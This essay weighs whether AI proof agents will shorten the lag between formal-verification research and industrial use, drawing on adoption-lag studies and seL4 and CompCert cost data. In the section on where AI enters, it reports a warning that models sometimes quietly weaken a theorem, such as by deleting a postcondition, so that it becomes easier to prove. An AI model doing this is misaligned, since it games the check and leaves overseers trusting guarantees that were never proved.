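# Whether AI-automated theorem proving will shorten the lag between formal-methods research and industrial use

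## The parts of a software proof and the argument for faster adoption

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or hardware design does what a precise description requires, with a machine checking the proof. It is one of a wider family of mathematical techniques called formal methods. Testing checks a program only on chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the description allows.

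Researchers have built tools for proving software correct since the 1960s, and have used them to verify a C compiler, an operating-system kernel and libraries of cryptographic code. But the adoption lag of a technique, the time from the first published research result to a stated level of industrial use, has usually been a decade or more in this field. The common explanation is that people had to write the proofs by hand. Language models can now write many such proofs, and some researchers expect the lag to shrink. Whether it does will depend on which parts of the work the models take over.

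### Code, specification, proof and checker

A verification has four parts: the code; the specification, which states precisely what the code must do; the proof that the code meets the specification; and the checker, a program that accepts or rejects the proof. The example below, a function that finds the largest number in a list, shows how they fit together. It adapts Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a sample program for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

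```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures  m in xs
  ensures  forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= m
{
  m := xs[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |xs|
    invariant m in xs
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> xs[k] <= m
  {
    if xs[n] > m { m := xs[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification is the three lines that begin with "requires" and "ensures". The first is the precondition, which whoever calls the function must meet: the list may not be empty. The other two are postconditions, which the function must deliver: the answer `m` occurs in the list, and no element of the list is larger than `m`. Neither postcondition would do alone. A function that always returned the first element would satisfy one of them, and a function that returned the true maximum plus one would satisfy the other. The original file also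 contains a short lemma to the effect that any two numbers meeting both postconditions are equal, so the specification leaves exactly one right answer. (An English comment in the same file calls the postconditions "preconditions". Dafny does not check comments.)

The three "invariant" lines are the part of the proof that a person supplies. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and again after every pass. Here `n` counts the elements examined so far, and the invariant is, in effect, that `m` is the largest of the first `n` elements. This is true at the start, when `n` is 1 and `m` is the first element. If it is true before a pass, it is true for `n + 1` afterward, because the pass compares the next element with `m` and keeps the larger. The loop stops when `n` reaches the length of the list, so `m` is then the largest element in the list.

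A verifier splits this argument into proof obligations, logical statements that must all hold for the verification to succeed. One is that the element `xs[0]` exists, which follows from the precondition. Others are that the invariants hold at the start, that each pass preserves them, that they imply the postconditions at the end, and that the loop ends. Course notes from the University of Maryland show the obligations coming up one at a time for the counterpart function, which finds the smallest element. Dafny first rejects the access to the first element because the array might be empty. Once the programmer adds a precondition, Dafny accepts the access but still cannot verify the postcondition without a loop invariant.

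### Two kinds of tool

Tools differ in how much of the proof they leave to people. In proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, people write proofs and the machine checks every step. To verify the maximum function, a user defines it, states the theorem and then guides the proof with short commands called tactics. These begin an induction on the list, split the proof into cases according to whether the new element exceeds the old maximum, and apply a known fact about inequalities. Tactics can safely be complex or even unreliable because a kernel, a small proof checker that implements only the rules of the logic, checks their output. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, treats producing a proof object that a small kernel can check as the defining feature of a proof assistant. It mentions one attempt at a minimal checker, for proofs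 about machine code, that took fewer than 2,700 lines.

Dafny and Verus, which works on Rust programs, are solver-backed verifiers. They turn annotated code into proof obligations and pass most of them to an automatic solver. Users write the specification and the hints, but never see most of the logical steps. According to the Verus guide, the solver can often prove simple facts about integer arithmetic unaided, but it usually cannot carry out an induction by itself. *AutoVerus* (2024), which describes a project that uses a language model to supply the hints, works through an example whose hints are loop invariants and assertions that point the solver towards an intermediate fact. When verification fails, the user also has to find out why. Koenig and Leino explain in *Getting Started with Dafny* that either the code and the annotations disagree or the solver was too weak to complete the proof,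 and that it can be hard to tell which.

Proof tools that automate more can express less. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an essay from the verification company Galois, notes that solver queries use a logic simple enough for Amazon Web Services to run them a billion times a day in its storage security controls. Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, but even experts find them slow. The essay also separates proving a theorem from the work around it, which includes deciding what concepts the theory needs, putting them into the tool's language, breaking large claims into lemmas and finding out why the tool rejected something. The maximum function needs only three lines of invariant, so it doesn't show how much labour this takes. Published projects often carry three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning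 and Recursive Inference* (2026).

### What nobody proves

Every guarantee rests on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Ringer and colleagues sort it into formal models of components, such as a model of the processor; components that have no model, such as the operating system; and the tools that check the proof. According to *Trust*, a guide to Lean's internals, someone who believes a theorem about the maximum function trusts Lean's logic, its kernel and the underlying hardware. Someone who runs the compiled function also trusts Lean's compiler and the C compiler that completes the compilation.

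Kernels are small, but they do have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof, produced with help from AI, exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood three days later, and that Lean's team pushed a fix an hour after his report. Lean's developers (2026) encourage others to write independent kernels, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes errors that neither would catch alone. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted setting and that a separate tool check that the submitted proof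 establishes exactly that statement.

### Where AI enters

A proof agent is a language model that writes a proof, runs the checker, reads the errors and tries again. This suits language models because the checker rejects faulty proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the model as a tireless and fallible generator of candidates, which are judged by a checker that contains no AI. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq reports that an agent produced a 7,800-line proof in about four days, where a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The developer wrote none of the proof code, but chose which obligation to prove next and explained the reasoning when the agent got stuck. The developer also warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem without notice to make it easier to prove. In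 the maximum function, a model could do this by deleting a postcondition.

Models can also help with the specification. In autoformalization, a model translates ordinary language or mathematics into a formal language, though *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) observes that research communities use the word for subtly different tasks. Here, the model would turn "give me the biggest number in the list" into the "requires" and "ensures" lines. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes output that the formal tool accepts as well-formed from output that means the same as the original sentence. A translation that left out the line `m in xs` would still be well-formed. No proof checker can measure fidelity, the degree to which a formal specification matches what its writers meant.

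### The argument

The case for a shorter lag has three premises.

1. The labour of writing proofs by hand caused the long lags of the past.
2. AI removes most of that labour, on real software and not only on exercises.
3. No other step will hold adoption back for as long as proof labour did.

If all three premises are true, new results in formal methods should reach industrial use sooner than earlier ones did. Under premise 1, proof labour is the binding constraint, meaning the step that sets the pace, so speeding up the other steps changes little. Premise 3 is compatible with another step becoming the binding constraint next, as long as that step is not as slow as proof labour was.

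The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) made the best-known statement of the case in *Prediction*, a blog post of 8 December forecasting that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He writes that industrial engineers rarely use formal methods, even for aircraft and medical devices, because the proofs are laborious and require doctoral-level training. His main example is the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose proof took 20 person-years. He estimates that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, though he calls this a wild guess. For most systems, then, bugs are expected to cost less than the proof that would remove them. He suggests this may be partly because users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs.

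Kleppmann expects AI to change both sides of that comparison. Models were already writing proof scripts under expert guidance, and he thought it "not hard to extrapolate" to full automation within a few years, which would make proof far cheaper. He also expected demand to rise, because people who receive large amounts of AI-generated code would rather have a proof than review it line by line. The checker makes up for the model's unreliability by rejecting invalid proofs, so the agent has to try again.

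He concedes that once proof is automatic, the difficulty moves to the specification, because someone with expertise must still establish that the properties proved are the ones people cared about. He replies that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand, and he thinks the risk of losing subtleties when AI helps with the translation is manageable. He also suspects that the limiting factor will soon be culture, meaning the time it takes people to realise that formal methods have become practical. Neither concession contradicts premise 3 as it stands, but the premise would fail if specification or cultural change took as long as proof did, and he doesn't estimate how long either will take.

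De Moura goes further in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). "The obstacle has always been cost," he writes, and he thinks that verified code generation could cut qualification work in aerospace, cars and medical devices from years to weeks. He also suggests making specification easier by using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. To specify a function that finds the maximum of a list, for example, one could write a program that sorts the list and takes the last element, then have the AI prove that the fast version always gives the same answer. De Moura has a stake in the outcome. He thinks the next bottleneck is the verification platform, while Kleppmann thinks it is culture. Neither gives a date or a level of use, so the claim about the lag is more definite than anything either has committed to.

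Objections to premise 1 hold that something other than proof slowed adoption in the past. In *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026) of IBM Research attribute the slow adoption to the notation and expertise that formal specification languages require. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study with practitioners and academics, lists the maturity of the tools and the effort of writing specifications and annotations among the factors that determine adoption.

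One objection to Premise 2 is that success on small or tidy problems may not carry over to large production systems, or may still depend on expert supervision. The Galois essay reports that a job done with an agent in 2025 probably took longer than it would have by hand. The 2026 CertiRocq report gives evidence against the objection.

Most of the objections fall on premise 3.

- Specification: *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing verified security software, locates the new bottleneck in specifying the software correctly and reviewing it against the standard. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, supports joining AI to formal proof, yet counts requirements among the toughest disciplines in software engineering.
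- Integration: Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* complains that proofs made in different tools rarely connect with one another. *Formal Verification is Overrated* stresses the gaps between a specification, the implementation and the physical world.
- Upkeep: people in the interview study said that changes to code can invalidate existing proofs. Proof repair, the work of making a proof hold again after such a change, then recurs for as long as the software stays in use.
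- Acceptance: customers, regulators and managers have to accept a proof as evidence, and somebody has to pay for it. Kleppmann's remark about culture belongs here. So does his point about who bears the cost of bugs, which also counts against premise 1, because a developer who does not pay for bugs had little reason to buy proofs at any price.

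## What an adoption lag is and how long past ones lasted

Premise 1 presupposes that formal methods used to reach industry slowly. They usually did, but the length of any one lag depends on which start and end dates are chosen. The time from first publication to widest use can be divided into four intervals, and a lag can be measured to the end of any of them.

1. Idea to usable tool. This ends when people other than the inventors can run the technique on a problem of their own.
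2. Tool to first industrial use. This ends when a company relies on the technique in something it sells or operates.
3. First use to routine use in one sector, such as railway signalling or chip design.
4. Spread to ordinary software, such as web services and phone apps, where no regulator asks for unusual care.

Program proof shows how much the choice matters. Hoare logic, the system of preconditions and postconditions behind tools such as Dafny, was published in 1969. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes three Paris railway systems developed with the B method. Engineers using this method write a mathematical specification and prove that the code follows from it. SACEM, which controls train speeds on the RER A commuter line, dates from 1989. The automatic Métro line 14 has run since October 1998, and the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport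 since 2007. The lag from Hoare's paper is 20, 29 or 38 years, depending on the railway. None of these figures covers the fourth interval, since forty years after Hoare's paper Woodcock and colleagues still saw no widespread routine use except, arguably, for critical systems in certain domains.

Choosing a different start date changes the lag just as much. Jean-Raymond Abrial, the creator of B, published his book on the method in 1996, so the lag from the book to SACEM (1989) is minus seven years. The end date can also vary within a single project. *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), an essay in the Computer Things newsletter, dates line 14 to 1997, when the engineers finished their work, rather than 1998, when the system entered use.

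A company may also try a technique long before it depends on it. In 1993 and 1994 the avionics maker Rockwell Collins used PVS, a proof assistant then about a year old, to verify part of the microcode of one of its processors, and NASA paid for outside experts to help. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that the company repeated the experiment on a second processor, which it never manufactured, and that a third was certified in May 2005 to handle unclassified and top-secret data side by side, largely because of a machine-checked proof. By then the company had changed proof assistants, partly because the customer preferred another one. The lag is about one year if the trial counts as adoption and about twelve if only the certification does.

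### The 17-year estimate

The most quoted estimate of the lag comes from Redwine and Riddle's *Software Technology Maturation* (1985), which examined how long a software idea takes to become common practice and what could shorten that time. Pfleeger's slides on technology transfer, *Making change* (1998), list 17 technologies in the sample, including Unix, structured programming, compiler construction, cost models, an Air Force regulation and formal verification itself. Locklear's master's thesis, *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (2019), which recounts the study in detail, gives the number as 17 in one place and 14 in another.

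Case histories by experts in each field were used to find the year in which a technology entered each of six phases. The first phase is basic research. The second, concept formulation, begins with a key idea or a clear statement of the problem. The third, development and extension, begins with a clear solution in a paper or a demonstration. In the fourth, which begins once a usable version exists, the developers apply it to real problems, and in the fifth, people outside the developing group do the same. The sixth is popularization, with milestones when the technology has reached 40% and 70% of the community.

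The technologies took 17 years on average, with a range of 11 to 23. Of those 17 years, 7.5 fell between the technology being developed and becoming widely available, so more than half of the average lag passed before there was a finished technology to adopt.

Pfleeger quotes the end point as the moment when a technology "can be popularized and disseminated to the technical community at large". By that definition, the 17 years end when mass adoption starts, and reaching 40% of practitioners takes additional time. But Locklear describes the same result as the time to "widespread use", and many people who quote the figure read it that way. The difference is large for formal methods because their slowest interval has been the last one, between the start of mass adoption and widespread use.

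Formal verification had not reached popularization when the study appeared. Locklear places it in the fifth phase, in use outside the groups that developed it, while compiler construction had reached popularization in 1975 and Unix in 1982. The study's average lag covers only technologies that had reached popularization, so it leaves out the slowest. It is therefore a poor guide to verification, which had already taken longer than several of the other technologies in the study.

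Locklear reports that Redwine and Riddle said they had too few cases to establish a normal time, and that predicting one technology's course from those of others would be difficult, if not impossible. Pfleeger later noted that they had counted processes, standards and products as technologies. An average over these has no obvious meaning, since an Air Force regulation spreads because contractors have to follow it, while a compiler spreads because programmers like it. Pfleeger's examples of accelerated adoption include the use of formal methods by the UK Ministry of Defence, which could make demands of its suppliers.

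Of the 76 citing articles that Locklear could evaluate, 63 agreed with the estimate and 12 opposed it. Most of the 63 only cited the study, so the support is weaker than it looks. Ten articles applied the six phases to another technology, and one of those, on the architecture of robotic systems, arrived at about 20 years. A fair summary of this literature is that a technology takes 10 to 25 years to reach the threshold of general use. It would be a mistake to rely on the 17-year figure.

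### Dated cases

Individual histories are more useful, as long as each lag is reported with its start and end points. The dates in the first five rows below come from Woodcock and colleagues and the works they cite. The other seven rows cover well-known systems and use commonly given years, which may be off by a year or two.

| Technique and case | First result | End point | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
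| Program proof, SACEM | 1969 | Delivery for the RER A line, 1989 | 20 |
| Program proof, Métro line 14 | 1969 | In use, October 1998 | 29 |
| Lustre language, SCADE tool | 1987 | Airbus A340-500/600 secondary flight controls in operation, August 2002 | 15 |
| occam program transformation, T800 chip | 1987 | Floating-point unit complete, by 1990 | 3 at most |
| SLAM, Windows driver checking | 2002 | Part of Microsoft's driver development kit, by 2009 | 7 at most |
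| Model checking, chip design | 1981 | Regular use at large chip makers, late 1990s | about 15 |
| Abstract interpretation, Astrée | 1977 | Analysis of Airbus A340 flight-control code, 2003 | 26 |
| Separation logic, Infer | 2001 | In use at Facebook and released as open source, 2015 | 14 |
| CompCert | 2006 | Commercial sale, 2015 | 9 |
| seL4 | 2009 | Demonstration flights on an unmanned helicopter, 2015 | 6 |
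| HACL*, Firefox | 2017 | Release in the browser, 2017 | under 1 |
| Fiat-Crypto, BoringSSL | 2019 | In Google's cryptographic library, 2018 | below zero |

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a design. Abstract interpretation computes a safe approximation of everything a program could do, and Astrée uses it to look for run-time errors such as division by zero. Separation logic is used to reason about programs that manipulate shared memory, and Infer, Facebook's bug finder, grew out of it. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. HACL* is a library of verified cryptographic code, and Fiat-Crypto generates such code along with its proof.

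In the table, general ideas have longer lags than particular products, partly because of how the lags are counted. Fiat-Crypto has a negative lag when counted from its main paper, because BoringSSL included it before the paper appeared. But its proofs run in Rocq, whose development began in the 1980s, and the idea of proving a program correct is older still. Counted from Hoare's paper, the lag is 49 years. The end points also differ, so the six years for seL4, which end with a demonstration, are not comparable with the 15 for SCADE, which end with use in an airliner.

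The fast cases also involve a different kind of adoption. Redwine and Riddle measured how long a technique took to spread among people who build software, which is a slower process. When Mozilla added HACL* code to Firefox, it used C code that researchers had already verified. Its programmers did not have to start writing proofs, and the rest of the browser did not change. A verified component can reach very many users this way while only a few specialists use the technique that produced it.

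Some earlier cases were also fast. The British firm Inmos began designing its T800 processor by conventional means in 1986, and turned to formal methods when it saw how much testing the floating-point unit would need. Researchers translated the standard for floating-point arithmetic into a formal notation, and found problems in the standard in the process. They verified an existing software package against the formal version, then derived the chip's microcode from the package using a transformation system described in a 1987 paper. The formal development finished at least three months ahead of a parallel informal one, at a time when Inmos estimated that each month's delay cost a million dollars. Like the two cryptographic libraries, the T800 project involved a small component, a published standard to prove it against, and a buyer with a pressing reason to want it right. A handful of such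 successes after 2017 is therefore weak evidence that the lag in general has shortened.

### How far formal methods have spread

No survey gives the share of software firms that use formal methods. The large surveys sampled users or experts and asked about their experience.

A draft of the survey by Woodcock and colleagues draws on questionnaires about 54 industrial projects, and later authors credit the published version with 62. Woodcock and colleagues found the projects through publications, mailing lists and personal contacts, and they call the result a "highly biased sample". Teams that gave up on a proof assistant after a few months were unlikely to be included, and in 48 of the 54 cases the answers came from people who had worked on the project. It is therefore unsurprising that 92% reported better quality, none reported worse, and 94% agreed that the use of formal methods had succeeded.

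The sample is more useful for comparing techniques, because the bias towards enthusiasts affects all of them. Three of 21 projects from the 1990s (14%) had used model checking, compared with 16 of 27 from the following decade (59%), a rise that is very unlikely to be chance. The share using proof fell from 33% to 22%, a fall small enough to be chance. So among people already well disposed towards formal methods, model checking, the automatic technique, spread quickly and proof did not. Rockwell Collins had a similar experience. Once its tools could translate engineers' design models into a model checker's language within minutes, the developers of a cockpit display system wrote their own properties, and by the end of the project they were rerunning the checks after every design change. Theorem proving remained the choice for problems that model checking could not handle.

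For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) polled the field's leading figures. They began with the chairs and invited speakers of a conference on industrial formal methods, expanded the list to 230 names, cut it to 170 and received 130 replies. The 76% response rate is excellent, but the group was hand-picked and the survey collected opinions. Even these experts had reservations. While 60% thought formal methods could definitely or probably make software development cheaper, 82% thought academics had definitely or probably missed opportunities to apply them. Garavel and colleagues describe the success stories of fully mathematical, proof-based methods as isolated. They also mention that companies were moving engineers with formal-methods expertise to other priorities, especially artificial intelligence.

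In the most recent of the three large reviews, *Formal Methods in Industry* (December 2024), ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues present applications and testimonies selected from their own expertise rather than a statistical sample, and they say they want to make the case for teaching the subject. Two of the industry witnesses they quote, from Amazon Web Services and the chip-equipment maker ASML, are also co-authors. ASML model-checks the specified behaviour of its lithography machines and generates code from the checked models, and Amazon applies automated reasoning to its cloud infrastructure. These examples show that formal methods had spread beyond traditional sectors such as railways and aviation by 2024, but the review can't be used to estimate how many companies resemble these two.

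Estimates of adoption also depend on what counts as a formal method. Miller argues that people overlook much successful adoption because the methods changed their names on the way into industry, for example to "model-based development". Garavel and colleagues found four different definitions of formal methods in their experts' comments, ranging from any use of mathematics in computing to full proof only. A great many companies use formal methods if every advanced static analyser counts, but very few do if the term covers only machine-checked proofs that code meets a full specification. Proof agents are supposed to speed up this narrower kind of adoption.

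The sceptics' evidence is no better. The *Computer Things* essay argues that industry never had much interest in formal methods and that their use will never be widespread, though it expects considerable growth. Its author says he wrote it off the top of his head, and it is wrong on at least one point. It says that VDM, a specification method from IBM's Vienna laboratory, probably never sparked any industrial interest. But Woodcock and colleagues describe a project in which 50 to 60 people, none of whom had used the method before, used a version of VDM to develop firmware for a Japanese contactless-payment chip that went into millions of phones. The essay's broader judgement that formal methods were a minority practice in 2021 agrees with the surveys.

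### Old techniques and new results

Asking whether AI will shorten the lag can mean asking whether an old technique such as interactive proof will finally spread to ordinary software, or whether new results will reach industry sooner after publication than earlier ones did.

Kleppmann's forecast is about program proof, an old technique. If he is right, and proof assistants become ordinary equipment for programmers in 2029, program proof will have completed its fourth interval 60 years after Hoare's paper. That would be one of the longest lags on record, and it would raise the average for finished cases. It would not show whether a new logic or verification tool published in 2029 would be adopted faster. Automated proof might help such a tool, because its first users would need less training. It might also hold the tool back, if models write good proofs only in languages for which they have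 seen many examples.

It is harder to tell whether new results reach industry faster, because the only lags that can be measured for recent results are short ones. A 2024 paper that reached industry by 2026 has a lag of two years or less, while one that will reach industry in 2040 is missing from any table of lags compiled today. Suppose that researchers publish ten results every year, and that one is always adopted after a year and the other nine after 15. The average lag for the results of 1995 is 13.6 years. For the results of 2020 to 2025, measured in 2026, it is one year, because only the results that took a year are in use. Adoption seems to have become more than ten times faster, although the actual lags are the same.

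This objection applies to HACL* and Fiat-Crypto. Both are recent and were adopted quickly, but research from the same years that takes longer to adopt would not show up yet. The project surveys have a related problem. Woodcock and colleagues point out that their sample probably misses projects still under way, and that recent projects were easier to find than old ones. These two errors bias the sample in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

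The remedy is to set a period in advance and count failures along with successes. One could list all the verification results published in a given year, calculate the share that reached a stated level of use within, say, five years, and compare the shares for 2010 and 2020. None of the surveys does this. For results published in 2025, when Kleppmann made his forecast, the five years end in 2030. The early intervals can be observed sooner, since a year or two is enough to see whether a new idea has become a usable tool or whether a company has put a proved component into a product. Evidence from 2024 to 2026 can therefore show that a particular step has become faster, but it is too early to show that the lag to routine use has shortened.

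## Whether the cost of human proof caused the lag

Premise 1 is that past lags were long because writing proofs by hand took so much labour. The labour was certainly heavy, but it is harder to establish whether it determined how quickly industry adopted formal methods, because something other than labour can delay the adoption of a laborious technique.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The best record of proof labour comes from seL4, the microkernel in Kleppmann's main example. A microkernel provides only a few basic mechanisms, such as threads, message passing and keeping programs apart in memory. The developers described seL4 at three levels. The abstract specification states what each kernel call must do. The executable specification, which a tool generated from a prototype written in Haskell, adds data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code. One proof shows that the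 executable specification meets the abstract one, and another shows that the C code meets the executable specification. In 2009 the team published how much work each level and each proof had taken.

| Item | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, with design, documentation and testing | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 2 person-years |
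| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | 3 person-months, to set up the translator |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | 2 person-months |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 110,000 lines of Isabelle | 8 person-years |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 55,000 lines of Isabelle | just under 3 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | about 35,000 lines, including generated proofs | 9 person-years |

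These items add up to nearly 23 person-years, though Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the whole project at about 25. The nine person-years in the last row went into work that later projects could reuse, such as libraries for reasoning about fixed-size machine words. Without them, the kernel took just under 14 person-years, of which proof accounts for 80% and the abstract specification for 2%. Many writers overlook this distinction. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), an essay on misleading statistics in the field, objects to the usual summary of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines because the hand-written proof of the kernel itself took 11 person-years and 165,000 lines.

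Each line of C took 19 lines of kernel-specific proof and 0.28 person-days, or a little over two hours, assuming 220 working days a year. Including the reusable tools, it took 23 lines and half a person-day. Designing and writing the code, including the prototype, took less than half an hour per line. The proof left out 1,200 lines of start-up code. If we count only the 7,500 lines the team verified, the kernel-specific figures rise to 22 lines and 0.32 person-days per line of C.

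Much of this labour went beyond writing down arguments that people already understood. About 80% of the effort on the larger proof went into invariants, statements about the kernel's data that must be true before and after every call. The team proved more than 150 of them. The work also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of those changes fixed mistakes in the algorithms or the design. Some of the eight person-years therefore went into design review, and the four months for the abstract specification understate the work needed to get it right.

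CompCert was a smaller project. Its first verified version had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years over five calendar years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Xavier Leroy, who led the project, gave 50,000 lines and four person-years in a 2011 talk, *Verifying a compiler*. These figures work out to 12,500 to 14,000 lines per person-year, compared with 15,000 for the kernel-specific proof of seL4. The rates may be close partly by chance, since CompCert's lines include the compiler itself and a line of Rocq does not take the same amount of work as a line of Isabelle.

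Researchers have used the seL4 records to study what makes a proof long. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that the length of the formal specification correlates with the length of the code. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, compared nine related projects and found a strong linear relationship between effort and lines of proof. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large developments. They found that proof length grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by the number of definitions it depends on. If a statement that depends on 10 definitions needs 50 lines of proof, one that depends on 20 would need about 200.

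Together the results suggest that doubling the size of a specification quadruples the work of proving it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), because the studies measured different things and nobody had yet turned them into a working forecast. The quadratic relationship is also much weaker in most cases if the count includes definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. A wider check of about 200 Isabelle developments found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, though software verification was well represented among the best fits.

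seL4's ratio of 19 lines of proof per line of code can't be used to estimate the cost of verifying other software, because the length of a proof depends on the property being proved as well as the code. A proof that the maximum function returns some element of the list is shorter than a proof that it returns the largest, although the code is identical. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* calls the ratio of proof to code meaningless for this reason.

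### Why proof looks like the obstacle

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) states premise 1 in its usual form. It says that verifying systems such as seL4 and CompCert took years of expert work, and it calls such costs a major barrier to widespread adoption.

Verified software did cost more. Klein and colleagues put the cost of the seL4 verification at about five times that of good ordinary engineering for embedded systems. In 2009 the team hoped to build and verify a new kernel in eight person-years, six of them spent on proof. That was still twice what a standard cost model estimated for a conventional kernel of that size, so a company would have paid double for a benefit that, as Kleppmann suggests, goes largely to its users.

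Few people could do the work. In *Formal Methods Adoption in Industry*, a report on his own experience, Tyler (2023) names specialised languages and mathematical logic as the primary hurdles, and adds that verification tools still generally need guidance from someone with specialised knowledge. The work was also hard to budget for. A project leader has to quote a price and commit to a delivery date, but Klein and colleagues could offer no reliable way to do either for a proof. Changing the code later could also require more proof work, and one change to less than 5% of seL4's code took about a person-year of new proof.

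One part of the price comparison, however, is evidence against the premise that cost caused the lag. Klein and colleagues also concluded that verifying seL4 cost less than full high-assurance certification, the process of documents, reviews and tests that the most demanding customers require. At an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, that process would have cost $87 million for seL4. If price had been the main obstacle, these customers should have adopted proof first and quickly, because it cost less than what they were already paying for. But they save money only if the certifier accepts a proof in place of the usual evidence, and making proof cheaper does not ensure that.

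### Proofs that were already finished

seL4 reached demonstration flights six years after its proof was complete, and CompCert went on commercial sale nine years after its proof was. Later users did not have to write these proofs again, so if proof labour had caused the lag, adoption should have come sooner.

Both lags are measured from the first published result, which for seL4 was the announcement that the proof was complete. seL4's six-year lag therefore includes none of the labour in the table above. The original verification took about four years. If the proof had been instant and everything afterwards had gone as it did, the flights would have come at most four years earlier, and the lag would still have been six years.

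Other things filled those six years. The kernel's source code was not open to the public until 2014. The flights, on an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, were part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The proof already existed, but engineers still had to divide the mission computer's software into critical parts, such as flight planning, and untrusted parts, such as old code running inside a Linux virtual machine, and configure the kernel to keep the two apart. Klein and colleagues report that a team of professional attackers, given full control of the Linux virtual machine, could not break out and affect the rest of the system, though the same team had succeeded against the original vehicles.

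Defenders of premise 1 can reply that the proof was not really finished, since it covered one version of the kernel in one configuration. *3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012), a talk from NICTA, the Australian institute where the team worked, lists what the original proof took for granted: the compiler and linker, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code, cache management, and ARMv6 hardware. Proofs that the kernel protects data from unauthorised changes and leaks came later, as did a proof about the compiled binary. By 2017, eight years after the original proof, the seL4 proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to more than 600,000, and a version for 64-bit Intel processors was close to completion. The main statement in the seL4 website's summary still covers specific processor families, ARM and 64-bit RISC-V. CompCert grew as well, and the corresponding part of version 3.17 has 149,038 lines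 of Rocq.

The reply has some merit. A company that wanted guaranteed isolation on an Intel machine in 2010 was waiting for more proofs, so proof labour continued during the lag. But makers of ARM devices were not waiting for those proofs, and ARM was already dominant in phones and many other embedded products. The project also offered seL4 on several platforms before the proofs covered them, which suggests that some users would use the kernel without a proof for their hardware. Missing proofs can explain part of the six years, but the record contains no evidence that they explain most of it.

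### Automatic techniques and cryptographic code

Techniques that need little manual proof also spread slowly, which suggests that manual proof was not the main cause of delay. Model checking, which automatically searches through a design's states, took about 15 years to reach regular use at large chip makers, and abstract interpretation took 26 to reach Airbus flight-control code. Much of the wait was for technical progress. A design with 30 components that can each be on or off has more than a billion states, so model checkers were of little use on real chips until researchers found compact ways to represent large sets of states. Tools based on abstract interpretation had to become precise enough not to overwhelm engineers with false alarms.

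Once the tools worked, though, they spread more widely than manual proof. In the project sample of Woodcock and colleagues, use of model checking grew quickly after the 1990s, but use of proof did not. Comments in the expert survey by Garavel and colleagues are consistent with this. Three experts saw virtually no gap between research and practice at hardware companies, and others said static analysis had become part of industrial toolchains, sometimes without its users realising it was a formal method. So manual proof may have slowed the later intervals of adoption, from first use to routine use and beyond, even if it did not cause the long wait for a usable tool.

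Solver-backed verifiers are an intermediate case, since they automate most of the proof but still need hints. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* compares six verified systems and suggests that solver-backed tools need about a fifth as much proof as proof assistants for a specification of the same size. The essay does not establish that the trend lines behind this figure are reliable, and it adds that such tools can handle only fairly simple specifications. If the estimate is even roughly right, verifying simple software came to require much less proof work before language models could help, and the fivefold gap with ordinary engineering would have been mostly a problem for complex systems.

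By contrast, verified cryptographic code was adopted quickly, even though specialists had to write its proofs. Mozilla took up HACL* and Google took up Fiat-Crypto almost at once. Neither they nor seL4's users had to write the proofs themselves, so something else must explain why the lags differed so much.

The most likely explanation is how much an adopter had to change. A verified cryptographic routine can replace an older one without changes to the rest of the browser. Other software on a machine depends on the operating-system kernel, so adopting a new kernel means moving the device drivers and applications too. One weakness of this comparison is that HACL* and Fiat-Crypto are well known because companies adopted them, and nobody has counted the verified cryptographic routines that were never adopted.

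### What practitioners blame

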